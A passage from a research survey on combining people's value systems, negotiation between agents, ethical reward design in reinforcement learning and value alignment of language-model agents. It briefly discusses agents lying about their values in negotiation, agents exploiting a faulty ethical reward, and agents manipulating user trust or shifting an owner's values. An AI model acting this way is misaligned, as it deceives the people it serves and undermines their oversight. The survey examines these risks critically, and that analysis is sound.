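Suppose the third person's real weight is 0.6, and they reported 0.9 to get their way. An honest answer would have produced a consensus of 0 for *p* = 1, 0.2 for *p* = 2 and 0.3 for *p* = ∞. The lie doesn't change the median, but it raises the mean by 0.1 and the egalitarian result by 0.15.

The difference grows with the size of the group. If 999 people answer 0 and one person exaggerates, the mean moves by 0.0003, but the egalitarian result still moves by 0.15. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. The median is much safer, because someone already above it cannot raise it by claiming a higher weight.

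The egalitarian setting protects minorities because it responds strongly to one extreme answer, which also makes it easy to manipulate. No one can tell from the numbers alone whether that answer is sincere. Liscio and colleagues want economists and social scientists to help design rules that encourage honest reporting, but do not propose any such rules.

### What happened with real surveys

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study to illustrate it, not to draw conclusions about Europe. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness. The weight of religiosity is the share of a country's citizens who consider religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. The opinions of religious citizens determine how divorce and adoption by same-sex couples are judged under religiosity, and the opinions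 of other citizens determine how they are judged under permissiveness.

| Influence of each country | *p* | Weight of religiosity | Adoption, judged by religiosity | Adoption, judged by permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| Equal | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| By population | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |

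When a country's influence depends on its population, the utilitarian consensus ranks permissiveness first and accepts adoption. The egalitarian consensus reverses both results. Population doesn't affect the egalitarian consensus because it depends only on the two most extreme countries. The weight of 0.58 is the midpoint between the weights for Georgia and the Czech Republic, and it would stay the same if the weights for the other 32 countries took any values between those two.

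The "worst-off" party in this calculation is the country whose opinion is furthest from the consensus, not the same-sex couples who would bear the consequences of a rule against adoption. A designer who chooses *p* = ∞ to protect vulnerable people may therefore give more influence to extreme opinions about them.

Some of the figures are also less definite than they look. Lera-Leri and colleagues read the 0.504 in the first row as a barely noticeable preference for religiosity, but the result is a tie. In their data, 17 countries put religiosity first and 17 put permissiveness first, so any weight from 0.48 to 0.51 minimises the total distance equally well.

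The egalitarian setting has a similar problem because it determines the consensus only for the item with the largest disagreement. For the judgement of divorce under permissiveness, the 2022 paper reports an egalitarian consensus of 0.234, while the extended version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), reports 0.159 for the same countries. Both values correctly solve the problem as stated. Using the midpoint for every item would remove the ambiguity.

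The 2024 paper also applied the method to 795 participants in the Dutch energy survey. With *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and landscape tied for first place. With *p* from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness came first and landscape second. With *p* = ∞, the egalitarian ranking, all five values tied, which gives the council no guidance. Moving from the utilitarian to the egalitarian ranking reduced the largest gap between a participant and the consensus from three places to two, but raised the average gap by up to 8%.

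Both extremes also failed at combining people's views on which policies serve which values, and only the mean preserved the differences in support. The utilitarian consensus was that no policy serves any value, because no link between a policy and a value had majority support. The most popular link, between leadership and the municipality taking charge, had 45%. The egalitarian consensus was that every policy half-serves every value, because each link had at least one supporter and one dissenter.

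An intermediate setting is therefore often more useful, but whether it is closer to the utilitarian or the egalitarian extreme depends on the data and on what is being combined. Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a transition point at which the consensus is equally far from the two extremes, which was about 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. In the European data weighted by population, a *p* of 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for judgements about actions but on the utilitarian side for the weights of values. They advise decision-makers to plot the results for both judgements and weights before choosing *p*.

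### When people mean opposite things

Averaging can also produce a position that nobody holds. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) describes two people who both rank security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. If one rates carrying a gun at 1 for security and the other at −1, the mean is 0. The group's value system then puts security first and is neutral on guns, although both people have strong views on them.

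Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, which would also suit the two uHelp ideas of fairness, or leaving it out of the consensus when interpretations differ too much. They also propose judging a consensus by the decisions it leads to, a principle called minimal decision divergence. The best consensus is then the one whose ranking of actions is closest to the rankings that people's own value systems imply. This principle would suit a budget vote with few options, but they have not yet built a method that applies it.

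### Several agreements instead of one

If people fall into distinct groups, a single compromise may represent none of them. SVSL-P avoids this by learning separate weights for each cluster of people. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on how far each person is willing to concede.

Each person has an agent that starts from their value system and has a limit on how much its position can differ from a neighbour's. Two agents connect if their positions differ by less than both limits. Each agent then repeatedly moves towards its neighbours, while a gradually weakening pull draws it back towards its user's original position. Agents disconnect if their difference exceeds either limit, and they can form new connections. Those that remain connected end up with a shared value system, without a central server collecting everyone's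 data.

Concessions cost more on values a person cares about. If a user rates an option at $x_i$ for a value with weight $\omega_i$, a group rating of *x* gives them a utility of

$$u_i(x)=-\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$$

In the paper's example, two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 out of 7, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the group settles on a rating of 4, the first loses 6.25 and the second loses 2.04.

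The published procedure does not fully enforce the limits, because it compares agents' current positions with each other rather than with their original positions. Suppose five people with the same weights rate the car at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each will concede at most 1.5. Each agent connects to the next, the positions draw together, and the group settles on 3. The people who started at 1 and 5 have then conceded 2, which exceeds their limit. A final check against everyone's original position would catch this.

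Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on 876 participants in the Dutch survey and on the European countries. They set the same limit on concessions for everyone, based on how much the value systems in the data differed, rather than asking anyone how far they would concede.

| Limit on concessions | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the differences | 45 | 11 |
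| Median difference | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest difference | 1 | not tested |

The median limit split the countries into a mainly eastern group, which also included Italy and Portugal and leaned towards religiosity, and a mainly western group, which leaned towards permissiveness. Stricter limits generally gave people an agreement closer to their own views than the single consensus did. This is partly automatic, since smaller groups fit their members better, and a group of one fits perfectly. The comparison also covered only the utilitarian and egalitarian settings of the older method, leaving out the mean, the setting most similar to the new method.

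Having several agreements is most useful when the decision-maker can make more than one decision. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in areas where different groups predominate. But one of the six options, becoming a major energy supplier for the whole country, ranked first in one of the eight Dutch groups and last in another. The municipality cannot adopt that option in only some neighbourhoods, so it would still have to choose between the groups.

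### Negotiating over values

By negotiating, agents can reach agreements that averaging their values would miss. Suppose one resident cares mostly about landscape and another mostly about cost. Averaging their weights makes both values moderately important. In a negotiation, the first could accept a more expensive contract to keep turbines off the horizon, and the second could accept the turbines' new location in return for a rebate. *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions* formalises such exchanges, in which agents give up demands tied to less important values to secure those tied to more important ones.

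Negotiation over several conflicting ethical values is still unusual. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) identifies it as a gap, noting that research on automated negotiation deals mainly with prices and resources. Some negotiating agents do consider the other parties. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) presents an agent that can trade its own gain against social welfare. When set to maximise social welfare alone, it outperformed the top agents from the 2015 to 2018 editions of an annual negotiation competition in most of the test scenarios. However, the agent's designers chose the measure of welfare, so the negotiation does not settle what counts as a fair outcome.

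Agents can also gain by lying in a negotiation, sometimes by understating how much they value a goal. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an example in which two agents can reach their goals by sharing a job. One role costs 2 and the other costs 6. The first agent's goal is worth 3 to it and the second's is worth 6, so their joint gain is 1. A rule that maximises the product of their gains assigns the roles by lottery, with the odds set so that each agent gains 0.5 on average. If the second agent claims that its goal is worth only 5.5, the joint gain appears to be 0.5, and the rule sets the odds so that each agent appears to gain 0.25. The second agent actually gains 0.75, because its goal is worth 0.5 more than it claimed.

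Agents that negotiate over values could also lie about their principles. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents built on language models make commitments to each other based on values, and lists as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming such commitments. An agreement may be unfair even if every agent is honest. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains language-model agents on 25 pairs of opposing personas and uses a judge to check whether both agents have explicitly accepted the same plan, but a plan in which one side gave up everything would pass that check.

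### Settling conflicts by moral principles

All these methods start from what people already want. In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate (2025) objects that existing attitudes may be unjust, and that how people behave doesn't show how they ought to behave. Woodgate therefore builds agents that follow principles from moral philosophy, which are justified independently of local opinion.

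In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) applied Rawls's maximin principle to agents that learn by trial and error. Their method, RAWL-E, adds an ethics module that compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after each action. In the simulations, an agent's reward rose by 0.4 if its action improved the position of the worst-off, fell by 0.4 if it could have helped but chose another action, and did not change if it had no way to help. The researchers compare the bonus to happiness at helping someone and the penalty to guilt.

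Four agents gathered berries on a grid. In one version, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees, and short agents could see only those on the ground. In the other, each agent had its own allotment, and some allotments were more productive. Agents could eat berries or throw them to someone else. Each agent also recorded its habits as rules, and a rule became a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it.

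Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of each society. The RAWL-E societies had higher total welfare and less inequality than societies whose agents received ordinary rewards for cooperation but had no ethics module. Their worst-off members also fared better, and the societies were more robust. The robustness result is puzzling because an agent starts with a health of 5 and loses 0.01 per step. Even an agent that never ate would still have a health of 4.5 after the maximum of 50 steps, so either a setting is misprinted or starvation was never a danger.

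Woodgate and Ajmeri then combined principles in a method called PriENE. After each action, the agent checks whether total well-being rose (utilitarianism), whether the worst-off agent gained (maximin) and whether well-being became more equal (egalitarianism). Each principle produces a reward or a penalty, and the agent learns from the average of these and from its own success. The researchers tested PriENE in another berry simulation, where each agent could collect only one colour of berry and some colours were scarce. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

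| Principle | Inequality (Gini index) | Berries of the worst-off | Total berries | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.1 | 95.1 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.1 | 100.6 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.5 | 106.2 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.8 | 94.8 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.6 | 106.9 |

PriENE gives the best balance, with low inequality and almost the highest total. Surprisingly, agents pursuing a principle were often not the best at achieving its aim. Compared with selfish agents, maximin agents barely improved the position of the worst-off, while egalitarian agents improved it by more than half. Utilitarian agents collected fewer berries in total than maximin agents. A principle that sounds right may therefore work badly as a training signal, so designers have to test its effects. Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary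 and report no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

Averaging the principles can also reward an action that seriously violates one of them. Suppose an action changes three agents' stores from 2, 10 and 30 berries to 1, 21 and 21. The total rises and the distribution becomes more equal, so the action satisfies two principles. The poorest agent has lost half its food, but the average is still a reward. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative that would prevent this, which is to penalise an action if it violates any principle.

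These agents also avoid much of the original problem, because everyone's well-being can be measured in berries. Frank and Harold have no common measure for comparing recognition with privacy, so someone has to decide which of them is worse off before maximin can settle their dispute.

### Who chooses the principle?

Choosing *p* or a moral principle is itself a value judgement, and people disagree about it. Woodgate acknowledges that an AI system built on one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it. Abia and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a public budget vote might choose *p* = 1 to limit the influence of a small group that only wants to undermine the process. That setting would also limit the influence of a small group with a legitimate complaint, and the organiser decides whether a complaint is legitimate.

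One reply is that nobody can avoid choosing *p*. A council that averages its residents' answers has chosen *p* = 2, even if it doesn't realise it. Setting *p* explicitly at least lets residents see the choice and object to it. This is a good argument for publishing *p*, but not for any particular value of *p*.

Abia and colleagues recommend a low *p* when opinions are fairly uniform and a high *p* when a minority has much more at stake. For example, replacing stairs with ramps may never win a popular vote. An intermediate value could correct for uneven turnout. In Paris, only about 6.5% of the population took part in the 2023 budget vote, and some studies suggest that participants in such votes tend to be wealthier. This advice is sensible, but someone must still judge who has more at stake. A high *p* also amplifies whichever opinions are unusual, and those may not belong to the people who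 need ramps.

Another answer is to let people choose the principle themselves, as Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to do by letting each person set their own *p*. The designer still has to decide how to combine their choices. If three people choose 1, 2 and ∞, for example, the median is 2 but the mean is infinite. People may also choose whichever principle gives them the result they want. In the example with weights of 0, 0 and 0.9, the first two people would vote for *p* = 1 and the third for *p* = ∞, which repeats the original disagreement.

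Discussion might help where voting does not, because people can change their minds and agree to compromises. Abia and colleagues point out that even a discussion that ends in disagreement can produce a shared understanding of the terms, which makes the answers easier to combine. But discussion takes time, depends on who turns up, and can lead to groupthink or more extreme opinions. Liscio and colleagues want stakeholders to be able to challenge the result and help adjust the settings, for example from utilitarian to egalitarian.

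A designer can also calculate the consensus for several values of *p* to see how much the choice matters. In the European data, every reported consensus was at least slightly favourable to divorce, so people could accept that result without agreeing on a principle. Whether the consensus was favourable to adoption by same-sex couples depended on *p* and on how much influence large countries had. In such a case the calculation cannot settle the dispute, and a public body should make the decision openly.

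## Can an agent learn by trial and error to act on values?

Once a group agrees on its priorities, an agent still has to learn behaviour that respects them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its policy to get more reward. A designer who wants the agent to respect a value can add a reward for doing so. Woodgate and colleagues, for example, gave agents 0.4 for helping the worst-off, a number they chose themselves. If such a bonus is too small, the agent will ignore it whenever its own task offers a larger reward, so researchers have looked for ways to calculate how large it must be.

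### Why one reward is not enough

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for bringing home an item and loses 2 for stealing it, so it has no reason to steal. If the designer later raises the reward for the item to 10, theft earns 8 and coming home empty-handed earns 0, so the robot learns to steal even though the penalty is the same. A slow but honest trip could also earn 8, so the two can't be told apart by their totals.

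Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in 2018 that ethical, legal and safety constraints are competing objectives, and that a weighted sum cannot handle them properly. Many researchers now keep the rewards separate, at least at the start. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many studies add an ethical reward to the ordinary one, while others treat ethics as a limit on what the agent may do. The review advises researchers to accept that these techniques are useful and to focus on how the objectives and constraints should represent ethics.

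Scalarisation turns a list of rewards back into one number that an agent can maximise. This number is usually a weighted sum, like the one for the taxi and the bus. Before choosing weights, a designer can discard any policy that another policy beats on one objective and at least equals on the rest. The policies that remain form the Pareto front.

A weighted sum cannot reach every policy on the Pareto front. Suppose three policies on the front score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights will make an agent learn the balanced policy. Weighted sums are still popular because they let designers use ordinary learning algorithms.

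### The smallest ethical weight

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) avoids this gap by requiring the agent to behave as ethically as possible and pursue its own task only within that limit, instead of seeking a compromise. The method starts with three rewards: $R_0$ for the agent's task, $R_N$ (zero or negative) for violating norms, and $R_E$ (zero or positive) for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on either $R_N$ or $R_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward of all the ethical policies.

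The agent receives a single reward, $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$. The designer has to find a weight *w* for which every policy that maximises this reward is ethical-optimal. Suppose an unethical route earns 10, and an ethical one earns 7 plus one unit of ethical reward. The ethical route is worth 7 + *w*, so *w* must be greater than 3. If *w* is 3, the routes tie and the agent might learn either.

With more policies, the same comparison gives

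$$w > \max_{\rho}\frac{V_0^{\rho}-V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*}-V_e^{\rho}}$$

Here $V_0$ is a policy's expected task reward and $V_e$ is its expected ethical reward. The star marks the ethical-optimal policy, and *ρ* is any unethical one. The numerator is the task reward the agent gains by behaving unethically, and the denominator is the ethical reward it gives up. The core of the proof that a suitable weight exists is that a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these fractions is the largest, and any weight above it works. The inequality has to hold from every state. The algorithm saves time by checking only policies that are best for some weight.

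Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced a test case, the Public Civility Game, at AAMAS 2020. An agent finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage at another agent, which is quickest, or push it into a bin, which takes longest. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for each step before that. It also loses 10 in ethical reward for throwing the garbage at the other agent and earns 10 for putting it in the bin.

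| Policy | Task | Norms | Praiseworthy acts | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Respect the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, a standard learning algorithm learned to take the garbage to the bin on its way to the goal. This confirms the calculation, but the game was tiny and the other agent's behaviour was fixed.

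### What the guarantee assumes

In *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, Mayoral-Macau (2025) argues that alignment should not be left to whoever owns the learning algorithm. If agents receive separate rewards, their owners can choose to put profit first. If the environment gives only the combined reward, any algorithm that maximises it will produce aligned behaviour. The same reasoning led Montes and Sierra to align norms instead of agents.

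The claim about "any algorithm" needs a qualification, because learning algorithms usually discount later rewards and owners choose by how much. The values in the table match a discount factor of 0.7, which makes a reward worth 30% less for each step of delay. Repeating the calculation with a factor of 0.9 lowers the required weight from 0.7 to 0.3, while a factor of 0.6 raises it to 0.9. An agent with a factor of 0.6 would therefore ignore the bin in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' environment. An owner could also defeat the design by adding a private reward for speed. The designer needs to control both the discount factor and the rewards, or set the weight well above the required minimum.

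The guarantee also requires that an ethical policy exist. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this to the principle that "ought implies can", but their condition is stronger, because a single policy must be the best possible on both norms and praiseworthy acts. Suppose a driver can save a patient only by breaking the speed limit, with a penalty of 1 for speeding and a reward of 10 for the rescue. No policy is best on both counts, so the guarantee does not apply. If both values have the same weight, the agent will speed however large that weight is, because 10 is more than 1. If the penalty were 10 and the reward 1, the agent would let the patient die. The designer therefore has to settle conflicts between values when writing the rewards, and the method does not help with this.

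The remaining assumptions are technical. The environment must be finite, the designer must know it well enough to calculate the value of each policy, and the agent must find an optimal policy.

An agent trained this way may be aligned without being value-aware in Osman's sense. The designer kept the rewards separate to make the trade-off visible, but the agent receives them as one number. It needs no representation of civility, so it cannot explain that it used the bin out of respect for others. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the turn to reinforcement learning has sidelined philosophy, and they look for clearer criteria for when a learned behaviour counts as moral.

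### Several learners in a large environment

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The goal then becomes a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extended their method to this case and tested it in the Ethical Gathering Game, where agents collect apples to survive and can share them through a donation box. According to Mayoral-Macau, the exact method scaled so poorly that they had to shrink the game to a 3-by-4 grid with two agents.

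Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, replaced the exact calculation with a search:

1. They train a reference set of policies with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward before the agents' own rewards.
2. They pick a weight halfway between 0 and an upper limit, combine the rewards, and train new agents on the result.
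3. If the new agents earn nearly as much ethical reward as the reference policies, they try a smaller weight. If not, they try a larger one.
4. They stop when the range of possible weights is narrow enough.

The test had more than 10⁶⁴ possible states and five agents, each of which saw only part of the grid. Each agent needed 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents had an 85% chance of picking up an apple and inefficient ones only 15%, so the inefficient agents depended on donations. An agent with enough apples earned 0.7 in ethical reward for donating one and lost 1 for taking one from the box.

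The search found a weight of 2.5 when two of the five agents were efficient and about 1.72 when four were. The researchers then trained new agents independently in the finished environments. The table shows how often all five survived.

| Policies | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without ethical rewards | 10% | 66% |
| Reference policies | 100% | 99% |
| Trained in the ethical environment | 100% | 98% |

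The method works in this game, but the result is weaker than the original theorem. In the original, every optimal policy is ethical. The definition for several agents only requires that at least one equilibrium be ethical, so the agents could in principle settle on one that isn't. The search also assumes that a large enough weight exists, and it allows a gap of up to 4 in total ethical reward, which equals the penalty for four unjustified withdrawals from the box.

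Adding up the agents' rewards can also hide one agent's loss. In the group with four efficient agents, total ethical reward was almost the same as under the reference policies (29.3 compared with 29.1). But the one inefficient agent's reward fell from −7.9 to −18.1 because the efficient agents gathered more apples and left fewer for it, though it still usually survived. A designer who cares about the weakest agent should check its results separately.

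Weights of 5 or more on the ethical reward noticeably reduced the agents' own rewards and barely increased their ethical rewards. In the exact single-agent theory, a larger weight does no harm because the same policy stays optimal, but with approximate learning, a very large ethical reward can make agents neglect the task. The designer therefore needs a fairly precise weight, and finding one required seven training runs for each environment, six of them averaging 70 million steps.

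### Ethical on average

A weighted sum can also hide occasional bad behaviour. Suppose one agent harms one creature in each of ten games, and another harms none in nine games and ten in the last. Their averages are equal, so no weight on harm can separate them. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that good behaviour in one game does not make up for harm in another. They distinguish two ways of applying a utility function *u* to the total rewards **G** of a game:

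$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The expression on the left applies *u* to the average over games, while the one on the right applies *u* to each game and then averages the results. They are equal if *u* is a weighted sum, but they can differ if, for example, *u* stops counting an agent's score once the agent has killed more than one creature.

The researchers trained agents in Craftax, a large survival game in which harmless animals are easy food. Without ethical rewards, agents scored 37.1 on average and killed a harmless animal in 95% of games. The strictest version of each method almost eliminated this killing but lowered the score by about 16%. A simple weighted sum can therefore enforce a strict prohibition even in a large game, though there is no proof that it will.

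The methods differed more when some killing was allowed. In the next table, the rule for each game had an explicit limit of one kill per game, and the self-adjusting weight had an explicit limit of half a kill per game on average.

| Method | Average score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to each game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
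| Self-adjusting weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The comparison is, if anything, unfair to the fixed weight, although Singh and colleagues consider it generous because that agent scored higher. Agents score higher partly by killing more, and this one killed almost twice as often per step as the agent with the rule, so some of its bad games reflect a higher average kill rate. Another agent with a fixed weight scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of games. The agent with the rule for each game still scored higher and killed less in its bad games, but its advantage is much smaller than the table suggests.

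In a second task, where agents were supposed to limit how much wood they cut, the difference was larger. Agents with the rule went more than one unit over the limit in 10% of games, while agents with the self-adjusting weight did so in 55%. However, one training run for this task collapsed, and there were only three runs per setting.

### When the ethical reward is wrong

All these methods assume that the ethical reward describes what people want. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state this assumption, treating writing the reward as a separate problem and solving only the problem of weighting it. If the reward is wrong, like the reversed give-and-take formula for uHelp, a guarantee that the agent will maximise it makes matters worse.

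Smaller errors can do similar damage. In the Ethical Gathering Game, donating an apple and taking it back changes an agent's ethical reward by 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. If the designer had set the reward for donating at 1.2, each repetition would add 0.2 to the agent's ethical reward. With a large enough weight on that reward, an agent could do better by moving the same apple in and out of the box than by feeding anyone. The search for a weight would not reveal the problem, because it compares the agents with reference policies trained on the same faulty reward. To notice it, the designer would have to watch what the agents do or count survivors, a measure that does not depend on the ethical reward.

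### Learning the trade-off from people

A designer can avoid writing some of the rewards by learning them from people's behaviour. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine rewards learned from several demonstrators and use questions to find the right balance between them. MORAL does not assume that ethics always comes first. It works in four steps:

1. It learns a separate reward from each demonstrator's behaviour. The designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.
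2. It trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, using its current best estimate of the weights.
3. It shows a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. It looks for pairs where either answer would rule out many possible weights.
4. It updates the probability of each set of weights and returns to step 2.

In one test of MORAL, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people from a burning room and to spend as much time as possible at a fire extinguisher. MORAL learned the reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations and then asked 25 questions. The answers put rescues first and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. The agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An earlier method, which learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. MORAL had an advantage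 in this test because it also had the demonstrations and a hand-written reward for fighting the fire.

In a larger test, an agent delivered packages in a space with people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. After 25 questions, MORAL's agents mostly matched the requested balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. They broke more vases when delivery had a higher priority, because the hand-written delivery reward had no term for vases.

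In another test, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and tried to corrupt an agent by always preferring the example with more broken vases. The agent still learned to break fewer vases, because both demonstrators had avoided them and MORAL does not allow negative weights. No set of answers could reverse a habit that the demonstrators shared. As the researchers acknowledge, this protects people only if every learned reward is safe. It would also prevent someone from correcting a bad habit shared by all the demonstrators.

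The demonstrators and the person answering questions were all programs. When one answer in ten was random, the agents' behaviour moved noticeably further from the requested balance, and real people may be less consistent. MORAL also takes its answers from one person, so a group would still have to decide whose answers to use. Its most useful feature for real applications is probably that it needed only 25 questions, far fewer than the hundreds of judgements SVSL-P needed from each simulated firefighter or driver. But MORAL asks only about the balance between rewards it has already learned, while SVSL-P also has to learn what each value means.

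### When people adapt to the agent

MORAL and the ethical environments treat people's values as fixed during training. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (AAMAS 2026), Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues object that people's perceptions, expectations and values keep changing in response to what agents do. They describe a loop in which the agent models how a person sees it and deliberately influences that view. For example, an agent that notices a user trusts it less might work more slowly for a while to repair the relationship. People and agents would all have to identify and follow a shared, implicit social contract.

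Some evidence suggests that mutual adaptation improves performance. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) reports success in 85.5% of collaborative navigation tasks when both sides adapted, compared with 70.3% for the baseline. However, it is much harder to check whether a change in someone's values is an improvement than whether a navigation task succeeded.

Tsoi and colleagues warn that the loop could reinforce undesired behaviour. If an agent is rewarded for being trusted, seeming reliable might be easier than being reliable. *SPEAR* (2026) counts people's adaptation as better alignment only if their expectations and reliance come to match what the system can actually do. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its user expects 60%, winning back trust corrects a mistake. But if the agent is right 60% of the time, raising the user's expectations to 90% is manipulation, even if the user is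 happier.

This test works for trust because accuracy provides an independent standard, which values lack. McKinlay and colleagues warn that people may drift away from their own values as they adapt to agents, and recommend checking the values of both. A household robot could appear better aligned because it had changed its owner's values, much as an organisation can persuade its members to want what its norms require. A record of the owner's earlier ranking would at least let the owner see the change and decide whether to accept it.

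## What changes when the agents are language models?

In every agent described so far, values enter the decision at an identifiable place, such as the care robot's targets or the weight on an ethical reward. A language-model agent chooses its actions by generating text, and any values it has are in the billions of numbers adjusted during training. None of these numbers is a setting for privacy or fairness that a designer could read and change. The agent has no separate value model unless someone adds one.

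A language model can work with norms that nobody has translated into logic. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives an example of a norm from a classic multiagent system: O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park. A program can check whether the agent paid, but the rule makes no allowance for a child who runs into the park after a ball. A language model can read "visitors pay a fee" and discuss whether it applies to the child. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presents this as a promising alternative to encoding every norm by hand.

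A language model's ability to discuss a value is weak evidence that it will act on it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.3 between the values that models reported and the values they enacted, slightly below the 0.4 found for people. Models' priorities also depend on the setting. Tang and Yeh's *CoopValue* tested 24 models on 1,778 scenarios in which Schwartz's values conflict, and examined how the models' preferences varied with the type of cooperation.

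### Prompts, checkers and further training

The easiest way to give a language model a value is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it acts. This requires no training, but the model may not follow the instruction consistently. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, models performed up to 6.6% worse when told to "hold" a value than when asked to select it.

Another approach is to add a module that checks possible actions or chooses between them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes using a second language model to compare a response with social expectations. The module can also be a smaller program built for the purpose. *ValuePilot* (2025) has a decision module that considers which actions are feasible and how much a person cares about each value, much as the care robot does. In household scenarios, its decisions matched people's more closely than did those of the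 language models it was compared with.

Further training changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate examples of good responses, while direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs in which one response is better than the other. AI companies also rely on further training to shape their models' values. But Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) found in *Follow the Norm* that fine-tuning on norm-breaking data led models to break norms and justify doing so.

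### A community short of food

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to change the values of a whole community. Their simulation, CIVA, begins with 25 residents, each controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A resident starts with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses about one a day, and dies if it runs out. Every day, the residents exchange messages and decide whether to work, explore or spend resources to create a new resident. They can also give resources away, attack each other or propose merging two of the community's three factories.

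The factories can produce at most 25 units a day between them. A factory with *n* workers runs at an efficiency of

$$\eta(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

and its workers share the output equally. If the 25 residents split evenly among the factories, efficiency is 67% and they produce 16.7 units, although they need about 25. Merging all three factories would raise output to 24.9. The original community can therefore survive almost intact if it cooperates, but otherwise many residents will starve once their savings run out.

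An attack is tempting in these conditions. It has a 50% chance of success against someone with equal resources, and an 88% chance against someone with two fewer units. A successful attacker takes everything the victim had, and the victim leaves the simulation. A failed attack has no effect, so the attacker risks nothing by trying.

For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers had GPT-4o generate one prompt that told residents to hold the value and one that told them to reject it. They compared each community's population over time with that of a community given no such prompts, usually averaging three runs per condition. When everyone rejected benevolence or security, the population quickly collapsed. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while rejecting tradition produced a brief boom. Conformity made little difference.

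The researchers also estimated how many residents a stable community could lose before it tended to collapse. The estimate was 19.0 residents without value prompts and 5.4 when half the residents rejected benevolence. It also fell, to 11.2, when half rejected power, even though power sounds like a dangerous value. Residents who rejected power opposed hierarchy so strongly that they had little incentive to expand.

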